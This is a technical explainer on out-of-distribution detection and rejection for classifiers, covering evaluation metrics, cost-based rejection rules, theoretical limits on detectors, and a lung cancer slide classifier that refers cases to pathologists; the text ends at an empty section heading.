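# Out-of-distribution detection by rejection: when it helps and what must be known about the outliers in advance

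## Rejection, distribution shift and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. A model with such a detector can decline to answer and pass the input to a person or some other fallback. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver when it meets an unfamiliar scene and a food classifier that rejects selfies.

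A classifier trained to label photographs as cat or dog has no correct label for an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may still be confident, because it learned only the features that tell cats from dogs. If pointed shapes happened to separate the two animals, an airplane's tail fin could be enough for a confident answer. The designer can add a detector to reject unfamiliar inputs, but may not have thought of airplanes. One position in the field is that rejection helps only when the designer has anticipated the kind of unfamiliar input that will arrive.

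### Scores, thresholds and rejection

The training data come from a distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, here correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs. New inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Because so many other distributions are possible, a claim about OOD detection means little unless it specifies which ones count.

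For each input, the classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With a logit a for dog and b for cat, the softmax output for dog is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). If a exceeds b by 3.2, the output is 0.96. Because the outputs must sum to one, the cat-dog classifier cannot assign any probability to "neither". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) also point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small changes in the logits can change the output a lot, because the exponential grows fast.

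A detector scores every input, rejects those that score below a threshold, and leaves the rest to the classifier. Here, a higher score means a more familiar input. One simple score is the larger of the classifier's two softmax outputs. The table below lists invented values of this score for ten photographs.

| Photograph | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | ID | 0.99 |
| Tabby cat | ID | 0.97 |
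| Airplane | OOD | 0.96 |
| Poodle | ID | 0.94 |
| Siamese cat | ID | 0.88 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.81 |
| Dog half hidden by a chair | ID | 0.70 |
| Truck | OOD | 0.66 |
| Sofa | OOD | 0.58 |
| Page of text | OOD | 0.53 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the detector rejects one of the five ID photographs, the half-hidden dog, so the false alarm rate is 20%. It rejects four of the five OOD photographs, so the detection rate is 80%. The fifth, the airplane, passes and receives a label. A threshold of 0.965 would reject the airplane, but also the poodle and the Siamese cat, raising the false alarm rate to 60%.

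Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers usually report measures that do not depend on one designer's choice. FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With five ID photographs, accepting 95% means accepting all five, which puts the threshold at 0.70. The detector then also accepts the airplane and the fox, so FPR@95 is 40%. The name can mislead because it treats ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector missed, while a false alarm is a familiar input that it rejected.

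AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. In the table, two ID photographs score above the airplane, four above the fox, and all five above each of the other three outliers. So 21 of the table's 25 ID-OOD pairs are ordered correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This counts as "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel give in a footnote and call debatable.

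The detector may be less useful in practice if outliers are rare. Suppose that only 10 of every 1,000 inputs are OOD and that the rates at the 0.85 threshold hold. The detector then rejects 8 outliers and 198 ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, so only about 4% of its rejections are outliers. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common outliers are. For that reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that the detector was right to flag, and recall is the share of the inputs it should flag that it does flag.

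The false alarm rate depends only on ID data, so a designer can estimate it before deployment without knowing what outliers will appear. The other measures also need outliers, and their values change with the choice of outliers even when the classifier, the scores and the ID photographs stay the same. Removing the airplane and the fox from the table raises AUROC to 1 and lowers FPR@95 to zero. Keeping only those two as the outliers gives an AUROC of 0.6 and an FPR@95 of 100%.

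### New classes and new appearances

The airplane is an example of semantic shift because its class was absent from training, so none of the available labels is right. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves one of the known labels correct, as with a cartoon of a dog or a medical scan from another hospital's machine. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift formally as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A sketch of an airplane would show both shifts.

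Rejection is the only correct response to the airplane, but the classifier may well label the cartoon dog correctly, and a detector that rejects the picture discards that answer. According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection therefore concerns new classes, and detecting covariate shift remains controversial because a neighbouring branch of research tries to make models work across such shifts. They allow exceptions for medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want predictions only on inputs from the training distribution, and for game-playing systems that were not built to transfer to other games.

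Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, object to treating any second dataset as OOD. In their view, the outliers of practical interest differ from the training data in meaning, relative to a context the researcher specifies. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* departs further from the usual definition and proposes judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, wherever the inputs came from. By that standard, the monitor should accept a correctly labelled cartoon dog and reject a misclassified ordinary photograph of a cat. The paper's experiments on popular datasets indicate that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

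Researchers also sort outliers by how close they are to the training data. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, defines near OOD data as similar to the training data in appearance but different in meaning, and far OOD data as different in both. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox is near OOD and a page of text is far OOD.

Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, tested how well methods detect irrelevant inputs, such as a sofa that a phone app for dog breeds might label "bull terrier". They trained each network on one of five datasets (dogs, plant seedlings, food, birds and cars) and used the other four as outliers. When the networks had first been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled images, AUROC was close to its maximum and differed little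 between detection methods.

They then trained networks on 20 dog breeds and used five other breeds as the outliers. Depending on the method, AUROC now ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 with the same pretraining and from 0.49 to 0.69 without it. The higher figures need some care because ImageNet contains 118 dog breeds, including some of those held out, so the outliers were not entirely new to the pretrained networks. Techapanurak and Okatani left the overlap in deliberately because the same thing can happen in practice.

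"Near" and "far" describe how similar inputs look to people, which may not match how they score. An airplane looks nothing like a dog, but it scores higher than a poodle in the invented table.

The third scenario is an outdoor surveillance camera whose images deteriorate as it ages. The classes stay the same, so the operator mainly wants to know whether the classifier is still accurate. The operator can also pool many recent images before deciding, whereas the phone app has to decide about one photograph.

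### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that researchers use the term for several different things, and they separate four of them: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For the cat-dog classifier, a plain reading of the four names suggests examples like these:

- Transformed: the original kind of photograph after someone has blurred it, rotated it or added noise.
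- Related: cats and dogs from another source, such as the security cameras of an animal shelter.
- Complement: whatever the training classes leave out, including airplanes, foxes and sofas.
- Synthetic: images that no camera took, such as a grid of random pixels.

The standard definition is broad, counting data as out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever their distribution differs from the training distribution. If half the training photographs show dogs, a test set with 60% dogs is OOD, even though no single picture in it is unusual and a detector that examines one picture at a time has nothing to flag. The definition also covers both random pixels and unfamiliar animals, but success at detecting random pixels is poor evidence that a detector can detect unfamiliar animals.

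Farquhar and Gal worry that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases, so their paper includes a template for researchers to state the scope of the shift they studied. Li and colleagues count Farquhar and Gal among the critics who think detection may need tailoring to specific shifts. They also make a broader objection of their own, that when a classifier has seen only ID classes, nothing in its training requires it to learn what distinguishes outliers.

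### A short history

The idea that a classifier may refuse to answer is much older than deep learning. Early work on the reject option, including C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for trading errors against refusals, mostly dealt with ambiguous inputs from a known distribution. One-class classification and novelty detection addressed inputs from outside that distribution. In one-class classification, the method learns a boundary around examples of a single normal class. According to Yang and colleagues, a typical academic test treats one digit from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as normal and the other nine as novel.

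Open-set recognition added the requirement that the system also label the known classes correctly. In their survey, Yang and colleagues regard it as essentially the same problem as OOD detection, but tested differently. Open-set researchers usually divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers take the outliers from a second dataset. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data, which OOD researchers permit. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017.

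Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the deep-learning version of the problem its usual form. They used the largest softmax output as the score and set out standard tasks and measures. The experiments are old, and some of the networks were tiny by later standards (the digit classifier had three layers), but the results already show how much detection depends on the outliers. The digit classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99 against uniform random noise and 0.85 against typeface letters. A part-of-speech tagger (which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on) trained on newspaper text reached 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against weblogs, whose style is closer to that of a newspaper.

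The method can work even when the network's scores are badly wrong as probabilities, because detection depends on how the scores rank inputs. Given Gaussian noise, the digit classifier assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually scored even higher.

### Three degrees of advance knowledge

Before deployment, a designer may have samples of the actual outliers, a description of the kind to expect, or only a general assumption about how outliers differ from the training data.

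Having samples of the outliers makes detection much more like an ordinary classification task. If an animal shelter knows that visitors upload rabbits to its cat-dog classifier, it can collect rabbit photographs and train a model to recognise them. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, explains that supervised learning could separate atypical examples from typical ones if many atypical examples were available, and that OOD detection is for cases where they are scarce. Samples can also be used less visibly, to choose a detector's settings. Techapanurak and Okatani note that the original versions of two well-known detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, used some OOD samples in this way. Earlier studies they cite found that both did poorly when the outliers at test time came from a different distribution than those samples.

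With a description, the designer knows roughly what outliers to expect but has no actual examples of them. The shelter might expect photographs of other pets without knowing which pets. It can then gather or generate stand-ins, known as auxiliary outliers, and train the detector on those. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that this assumes the stand-ins represent the outliers of deployment. A description can also limit which inputs the detector must handle, without supplying any examples. Yang and colleagues mention a "not-hotdog" detector whose designers consider only realistic photographs and assume that nobody will submit a sketch.

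A general assumption about outliers does not specify a class or dataset. For example, one might assume that outliers lie far from the training data by some measure of distance, or that the classifier is less certain about them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes detecting everything that is not ID as provably impossible without assumptions, since outliers may occupy the same regions as ID inputs, and any rule will then make errors. The assumption about certainty fails for the airplane with a score of 0.96.

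The strength of the claim about anticipated inputs depends on which of these counts as anticipation. If the designer must have samples, one detector that reliably catches a kind of outlier nobody sampled refutes the claim. If a general assumption is enough, the impossibility result implies that the claim is true of every detector meant to catch all outliers, and the remaining dispute is over how often such assumptions hold for the inputs a deployed model receives.

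## When rejecting an input lowers the total cost

A detector can reject every outlier and still raise the total cost, because someone must then review each rejected input or the user goes without an answer. Whether the detector lowers the total cost depends on the cost of a mistake, the cost of a rejection and how often each kind of input arrives.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs c. Let m be the probability of the most likely class, given the input. A classifier that answers with that class is wrong with probability 1 − m, so accepting the input has an expected cost of 1 − m. Rejecting it costs c whatever the picture shows. Rejection is therefore cheaper when 1 − m > c, which is the same as

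m < 1 − c.

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. If a rejection costs 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. Suppose the invented scores for the cat and dog photographs are accurate probabilities. Accepting the Siamese cat at 0.88 has an expected cost of 0.12, so the system should accept it. For the half-hidden dog at 0.70, accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost. With two classes, m cannot fall below 0.5, so the classifier should never reject an input if a rejection costs more than half as much as a mistake.

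Chow's rule requires no knowledge of outliers because it assumes that there are none. The probability m describes ID inputs. It is the share of similar-looking cat and dog photographs that show the more likely animal. Accepting a picture of an airplane costs 1 whatever the value of m, because both labels are wrong. The airplane's score of 0.96 suggests an expected cost of 0.04, which is too low by a factor of 25.

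### The optimal rule when outliers can arrive

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the rule to a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. In their problem, the designer has a budget, the largest share of all inputs that the system may reject, and decides how bad it is to accept an outlier compared with mislabelling an ordinary input. They show that, under mild assumptions, this amounts to minimising a total of three charges:

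- c_in for each ID input that the system rejects
- c_out for each OOD input that it accepts
- 1 − c_in − c_out for each ID input that it accepts and mislabels

Now consider a single input x. Write p_in(x) for its probability density under the ID distribution, p_out(x) for its density under the OOD distribution and m(x) for its top class probability. Accepting x adds this to the expected total:

(1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · p_out(x)

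Rejecting it adds c_in · p_in(x). The best rule takes the cheaper option at every input. Dividing both sides by p_in(x) gives the condition for rejection:

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

If p_in(x) is zero, the system should reject x. The fraction in the second term is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely x is under the outlier distribution than under the training distribution. Setting c_out to zero removes that term and leaves Chow's rule. Setting c_in + c_out to 1 removes the first term, and the decision then depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is the optimal rule for pure OOD detection.

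The costs from Chow's rule fit the same form. Let every accepted mistake cost 1, every rejection cost c, and let p be the share of inputs that are OOD. Comparing the two options at x as before, the system should reject when

(1 − m) + (1 − c) · p / (1 − p) · (likelihood ratio) > c.

For the airplane, with m = 0.96, c = 0.3 and p = 0.01, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 37. If outliers made up 10% of inputs, it would have to exceed only 3.3. A designer can estimate m from labelled photographs of cats and dogs, but cannot estimate p or the distribution of the outliers from them.

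*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, proves that leaving out the ratio and relying on the top class probability can fail badly, even when the outliers are just one class missing from training. As an invented example, suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, but foxes sometimes turn up. One blurry picture is a fox with probability 0.90, a dog with probability 0.09 and a cat with probability 0.01. The classifier ignores the possibility of a fox, so it gives dog a probability of 0.09/0.10 = 0.90. A second picture is certainly not a fox and is a dog with probability 0.80, so the classifier gives dog 0.80. A rule that rejects inputs with a low top class probability would therefore reject the second picture before the first, even though the first is probably a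 fox.

Accepting the first picture has an expected cost of 0.91 and accepting the second 0.20. With c = 0.3, the system should reject the first and accept the second. No threshold on the top probability can do that, because the first picture has the higher top probability. In the pure detection version of this problem, Narasimhan and colleagues find that the optimal rule rejects when the top probability is *above* a threshold that varies from input to input, the reverse of the usual practice.

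They acknowledge that designers can seldom access the OOD distribution. They propose estimating the two quantities in the optimal rule separately and substituting the estimates. For the ratio, they use either an existing OOD score or an estimate from unlabelled data that mix ID and OOD inputs. They also show that the substitution adds at most four times the average error in the two estimates to the cost, with ID and OOD inputs weighted equally in that average. Estimates that are accurate on cats and dogs therefore guarantee little if they are poor on other inputs.

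### How the ranking of detectors changes

The usual measures of OOD detection count every rejected ID photograph as an error, even if the classifier would have mislabelled it. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis asked whether methods rank differently if rejecting a wrong ID prediction counts as a success.

They trained image classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them against nine OOD datasets, ranging from semantically similar ImageNet classes to colonoscopy frames and random noise. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50, averaged over five training runs. Each figure is the percentage of inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold keeps 95% of the *correct* ID predictions, so lower is better.

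| Score | Wrong ID predictions | All nine OOD datasets, mean | Similar ImageNet classes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 52.1 | 43.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 | 68.7 | 29.1 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 38.1 | 80.3 | 0.3 |
| SIRC | 54.0 | 30.1 | 58.9 | 4.9 |

Energy is a score computed from all the logits, and ViM adds a measure of how far the network's internal features are from their usual pattern. On average, both accept fewer outliers than the plain softmax score, but they also accept many more of the classifier's mistakes on ID inputs. On one dataset of plant and animal photographs, Xia and Bouganis attribute energy's advantage in ordinary OOD detection almost entirely to how it scores these mistakes. It gives wrong ID predictions scores closer to those of correct ones, which separates ID from OOD inputs better but makes the system worse at withholding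 bad answers.

SIRC, their own method, follows a softmax-based score for most inputs but gives weight to a second, feature-based score when that score is unusually low. The version in the table uses the entropy of the softmax outputs (how evenly they spread over the classes) and sets its two parameters from ID data alone. It detects wrong ID predictions slightly less well and outliers considerably better. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that it is still not optimal, because it multiplies its two components and the optimal rule adds them.

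The best method depends on the share of outliers and the relative cost of mistakes. When ID mistakes dominated the cost, the plain softmax score was best, but the gap narrowed as outliers became more common or were assigned a higher cost. Energy and ViM could do better than softmax when the outliers were far from the training data. On the datasets that Xia and Bouganis classed as close, both did worse than softmax at every mixture and relative cost they tried. They remark that a practitioner can choose the relative cost but can't control the share of outliers and probably knows little about it.

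### When a detector pays for itself

The same reasoning gives a simple test for adding a detector to a classifier that otherwise answers everything. It involves six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | What an estimate requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of inputs that are OOD | 0.01 | Deployment traffic |
| d | Detection rate | 0.95 | Samples of the outliers |
| L | Classifier's error rate on OOD inputs | 1 | The kind of shift, and often labelled samples |
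| f | False alarm rate | 0.05 | ID inputs |
| e | Classifier's error rate on falsely rejected ID inputs | 0.1 | Labelled ID inputs |
| c | Cost of a rejection, where a mistake costs 1 | 0.3 | Knowledge of the fallback |

Each detected outlier replaces an expected cost of L with a cost of c, a saving of L − c. Each false alarm replaces an expected cost of e with c, a loss of c − e. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives the net gain per input:

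p · d · (L − c) − (1 − p) · f · (c − e)

The detector in the example catches 95% of outliers and wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary inputs. The classifier mislabels every outlier that gets through. Out of 10,000 inputs, only 100 are outliers. The detector rejects 95 of them, which saves the equivalent of 66.5 mistakes, but it also rejects 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, which adds the equivalent of 99. The net result is 32.5 mistakes worse than having no detector. The detector breaks even when outliers make up about 1.5% of inputs.

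A stricter threshold might make rejection worthwhile. If cutting the false alarm rate to 1% lowered the detection rate to 60%, the saving would be 42 and the loss 19.8, a net gain of 22.2. But the designer cannot tell whether detection would fall to 60% or to 10% without some idea of what the outliers are like. A false alarm rate of 5% is only the convention behind FPR@95, so a business has no particular reason to choose it.

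The second term can also change sign. The network that Xia and Bouganis tested mislabels 19% of ordinary inputs. At the thresholds in their table, the softmax score rejects 5% of the network's correct predictions and 48% of its wrong ones, so about 69% of the ID inputs it rejects would have received a wrong label. With c = 0.3 and a cost of 1 for every accepted mistake, those rejections lower the total cost even if no outlier ever arrives. For energy, the share is 59%, and the threshold catches fewer mistakes overall. At the same costs, these figures imply that energy has a lower total cost than the softmax score only when outliers make up at least roughly 30% of the traffic, although it detects outliers better at any share.

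### Which of the quantities depend on the outliers

Under semantic shift, L is 1, but under covariate shift it can be much lower. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and the classifier mislabels 20% of its images (L = 0.2), while a referral to a specialist still counts as 0.3 of a mistake. A perfect detector would reject every image from the new scanner (d = 1) and raise no false alarms (f = 0). The net gain would then be p · (0.2 − 0.3), a loss of one mistake for every ten images from that scanner, and the loss would be smaller if the detector missed some of those images.

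The hospital could still gain by rejecting the images that the classifier is likely to get wrong. The loss comes from rejecting images merely because they are unfamiliar. Xia and Bouganis exclude this case by definition because they count an input as OOD only if its class is absent from training. They treat selective prediction under covariate shift as a different problem.

The detection rate varies just as much. At the threshold in the table, ViM rejects 99.7% of the noise images but only about 20% of the similar ImageNet classes. If outliers make up 3% of inputs in the worked example, a detector that catches 95% of them saves about 100 mistakes per 10,000 inputs, while one that catches 20% adds about 55. The designer cannot tell these two situations apart from measurements on ID data alone.

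The share p can also change without warning. An app that identifies dog breeds may receive almost only photos of dogs until a joke posted online prompts users to submit photos of their relatives.

A designer does not always have to know these numbers precisely. If p is 3% and the outliers come from new classes, the example detector lowers the total cost at any detection rate above about 46%, so a rough lower bound on that rate is enough. As long as L is at least c, the worst case is a detector that catches no outliers and only raises false alarms. This adds at most f · (c − e) to the total cost, or one mistake per 100 inputs in the example, and f, c and e can all be measured before deployment. Someone who fears large losses from unforeseen outliers may reasonably accept this increase without being able to describe those outliers. This limit does not hold under covariate shift, because each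 successful detection may then add to the total cost.

### What happens to rejected inputs

So far, c has been a single number, but it covers the cost of everything that happens after a rejection. If a person takes over, c includes their time, the delay and their own mistakes. A reviewer whose time costs 0.1 and who gets one case in five wrong has a total cost of 0.3. The cost may also differ between inputs. Anyone can see that a sofa is not a dog, so c is low for a sofa. A rare disease that is missing from the training data may also be unfamiliar to the doctor on duty, and then rejection helps less than the average c suggests.

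Reviewers' time is also limited, so Narasimhan and colleagues include a rejection budget in their problem. In the worked example, the detector sends 5.9% of all inputs to reviewers, and more than four-fifths of the inputs it sends are ordinary. If the share of outliers jumped to 20%, it would send 23%. A clinic staffed for 5.9% would then have a queue when the classifier was least reliable, and the cost of each further rejection would rise with the waiting time.

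Some systems have no safe default. The usual example of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver assumes that the driver is awake and has time to react. If not, the car has to act on its own. Braking hard on a motorway may be more dangerous than driving on, in which case c is greater than L and even a perfect detector does harm. The right action also depends on the unfamiliar object, since the car should brake for an animal it has never encountered but perhaps not for a drifting plastic sheet. Detecting that an object is unfamiliar does not show which action is right, so the designer must also know something about the outliers to choose the fallback.

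### A lung cancer classifier that refers cases to pathologists

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, June 2026) tests both kinds of rejection, for ambiguous cases and for inputs outside the model's scope. It presents TRUECAM, a framework that wraps around a classifier for microscope slides of lung tumours. The classifier has two labels, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which are the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer. The system divides each slide into small tiles, discards those that give little information about the subtype and combines the results for the rest.

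TRUECAM uses conformal prediction for ambiguous cases. It uses labelled slides from 100 patients outside the training set to calculate how inclusive its answers must be to contain the correct subtype for 95% of patients. It then assigns each new patient a set of possible subtypes. If the set contains both subtypes, the system abstains and can refer the case to a pathologist. The 95% guarantee requires new patients to resemble the 100 calibration patients, so it does not hold for other kinds of slides.

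With the standard Inception-v3 network and a target of 95%, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 of 89 test patients, and the number of wrong diagnoses fell from 14 to fewer than 4. Part of that drop came from changes to training that made the classifier more accurate. Judging from the reported accuracies, the improved classifier would have made around nine errors without abstaining, so the 15 referrals prevented perhaps five or six. At that rate, referrals are worthwhile if each costs less than about a third as much as a misdiagnosis.

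Zhang and colleagues tested detection of out-of-scope inputs on 218 slides of normal lung tissue taken from beside tumours. Such slides are near OOD and hard to recognise, and a laboratory might well submit one by mistake. In an equal mix of normal and tumour slides, the label sets contained the correct answer only 47.7% of the time. Most of the failures occurred because the normal slides had no correct label. Even if the label sets were right for 95% of the tumour slides, they would be right for only 47.5% of the mix. A threshold that caught 98.0% of the normal slides raised the figure to 93.1%, but it also rejected 13.1% of the tumour slides.

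An equal mixture favors the detector. If c is 0.3 and e is 0.1, as in the worked example, a detector with these rates breaks even when normal slides make up about 3.7% of submissions, and at 1% it raises the total cost. Zhang and colleagues simulated the mixtures rather than measuring one in a hospital, but they varied the proportions. With a further adjustment that makes the label sets larger as more outliers go undetected, coverage stayed close to 95% throughout, though abstention increased.

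The detector's performance also depended a good deal on the slides on which Zhang and colleagues tested it. They compared two scores, one based on the classifier's probabilities and one on its estimated uncertainty, and used whichever separated the normal slides better for each model. The probability score did better for Inception-v3 (AUROC 0.960 against 0.910), and the uncertainty score did better for CONCH, a larger pretrained model (0.993 against 0.854). They warn that a threshold chosen in testing may not work in deployment, where unexpected data can fall outside the range for which they calibrated it.

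The preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had used a different set of outliers, 631 slides of cancers from other organs. Both sets are sensible guesses about what might reach a lung cancer classifier by accident, but a good result on one does not establish the detection rate on the other, let alone on a damaged slide or a tumour type that neither set contains.

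In the published paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested rejection under covariate shift. They applied the Inception-v3 classifier to slides from a second cancer programme and excluded the least familiar ones, and accuracy on the remaining slides improved. This means the excluded slides were harder than average. But excluding them gives a net gain only if the classifier's error rate on them was higher than the cost of a referral, and the improvement in accuracy doesn't show that it was.

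That cost is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues did not test TRUECAM in a clinic where pathologists reviewed the rejected cases, and they call for prospective trials of how pathologists would use or override its answers and how patients would fare. They also suggest that pathologists could label the rejected slides and the developers could add them to the training data, so that some of today's outliers would no longer be outliers for the next version. The cost formula does not include this benefit.

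## Why the best detector depends on what it must detect

The optimal cost rule contains a likelihood ratio whose numerator is the density of the outliers, which a designer can seldom estimate. No score works against every kind of outlier, so none can remove the need for this density. The case where each input is a single number is enough to show why.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all detectors with the same false alarm rate, the one that rejects the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios has the highest detection rate. Rejecting a small region of inputs adds the region's ID probability to the false alarm rate and its OOD probability to the detection rate. The likelihood ratio, which is the OOD probability divided by the ID probability, is therefore the increase in detection rate per unit increase in false alarm rate.

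The proof is short. Let A be the region where the ratio exceeds some number k, and let B be the rejection region of another detector with no more false alarms than A. An input that only A rejects has p_out > k · p_in, and an input that only B rejects has p_out ≤ k · p_in. Adding up over all such inputs gives

detection rate of A − detection rate of B ≥ k · (false alarm rate of A − false alarm rate of B),

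and the right-hand side is never negative. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, note that the likelihood ratio therefore also gives the best possible AUROC.

Suppose ID inputs come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the designer tolerates 5% false alarms. If the outliers come from N(2, 1), the likelihood ratio at x, exp(2x − 2), grows with x, so the best detector rejects everything above 1.645. If the outliers come from N(−2, 1), the best detector rejects everything below −1.645.

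A designer who doesn't know which way the outliers lie might reject both tails, beyond ±1.96. This is also a likelihood ratio test, for outliers that come equally often from N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1). This test has no power against outliers packed tightly around zero, such as those from N(0, 0.01). The likelihood ratio for those outliers is 10 · exp(−49.5x²), which is highest at zero, so the best detector rejects points near zero and accepts both tails.

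| Detector | Detects of N(2, 1) | Detects of N(−2, 1) | Detects of N(0, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% | Almost none |
| Reject beyond 1.96 on either side | 52% | 52% | Almost none |
| Reject within 0.063 of zero | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47% |

All three detectors reject 5% of ID inputs, so we can't use ID data to choose between them. Rankings of real detectors also vary across datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors including the softmax score, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and found none inherently better than the others.

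### Outliers that a given detector cannot detect

For almost any detector, one can construct an OOD distribution that it misses completely. If a detector rejects a share α of ID inputs, where 0 < α < 1, the ID inputs it accepts follow a new distribution. This distribution is OOD by the broad definition because, unlike the ID distribution, it never produces inputs that the detector rejects.

This argument doesn't apply to a detector that never raises a false alarm, but such a detector can reject only inputs that the ID distribution never produces. In the N(0, 1) example, any number can occur, so it would reject nothing.

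By itself, the argument matters little in practice. For the cat-dog classifier, the new distribution consists of ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, with the unusual ones removed. Nobody needs a detector to reject these photographs, and they are nearly impossible to tell apart from ID inputs. With α at 5%, even the optimal detector for this distribution would catch only 5.3% of it at a 5% false alarm rate.

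Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove the stronger result that, for any score, there are OOD distributions whose detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The result holds even if the designer knows the ID distribution exactly, so it does not come from a shortage of training data. It requires only that different inputs share the same score, over some range of scores that ID inputs receive.

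The proof relies on a score reducing a whole image to one number. An OOD distribution can replace each ID input with a different input that has the same score. The ID and OOD scores then have the same distribution even though the inputs differ, so no threshold on the score can separate ID from OOD inputs.

Their example uses points on a plane, with both coordinates drawn independently from N(0, 1). The density at a point depends only on its distance from the origin, so moving each point along a circle around the origin to the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal leaves its density unchanged. A plot would show the original points as a round cloud and the moved points as a line, but a detector based on this density cannot tell the two sets apart.

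Someone who expects these outliers can catch all of them, with practically no false alarms, by rejecting points very close to the diagonal. But that detector would accept a point at (10, −10), which a density threshold would reject. The difficulty is choosing one score for both kinds of outlier.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a claim about a detector must specify the family of outliers. Their theorem does not show that the undetectable distributions resemble anything a deployed model will receive. It may take an adversary or an unlucky coincidence to produce one that matches the scores exactly.

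### How thinly a detector can spread its power

Janssen (2000) quantifies the trade-off in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*. A goodness-of-fit test asks whether data come from a particular distribution without specifying an alternative, and is the classical counterpart of OOD detection. Many of these tests detect any fixed departure given enough data, which is why people often trust them. Janssen examined departures that are only just detectable.

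His theorem covers a general model of normal shifts, of which the following is a simple case. Let each input have many independent features, all N(0, 1) for ID inputs, and let an outlier shift one feature by an amount K. For any detector with false alarm rate α, take its detection rate for each feature, subtract α and square the result. The sum over all features is at most

α(1 − α) · (exp(K²) − 1).

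With α = 0.05 and K = 2, the limit is about 2.55. If the designer knows which feature will shift, and in which direction, the detector can catch 64% of these outliers (first row of the table above). To protect every feature equally, the designer must divide the 2.55 among them. The detection rate is then at most 55% with 10 features, 21% with 100, and 6.6% with 10,000, which is barely above the false alarm rate.

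Pooling more inputs makes smaller shifts detectable, but the designer still faces the same trade-off for shifts that are only just detectable. If a detector examines n inputs together and the shift shrinks as 1/√n, the best test for a known shift keeps the same power, and Janssen shows that the limit for all tests also stays the same. In *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, Janssen finds that further limits on power become flat as the number of dimensions grows.

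For large shifts, however, the limit grows so quickly with K that it soon rules out almost nothing. Suppose the detector rejects an input whenever any of its 10,000 features exceeds about 4.41, which gives 5% false alarms. If one unknown feature shifts upwards by 6, the detector catches about 95% of the outliers. If it shifts by only 2, the detector catches 5.8%. The designer does not need to know which feature will change, as long as it changes by a lot and the detector measures it.

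Janssen advises finding out which departures a test favours, and choosing a test according to the departures an experiment might plausibly produce. For instance, the widely used Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares a sample's cumulative distribution with the expected one, is roughly most sensitive to a change in the median.

### Why low density is no substitute

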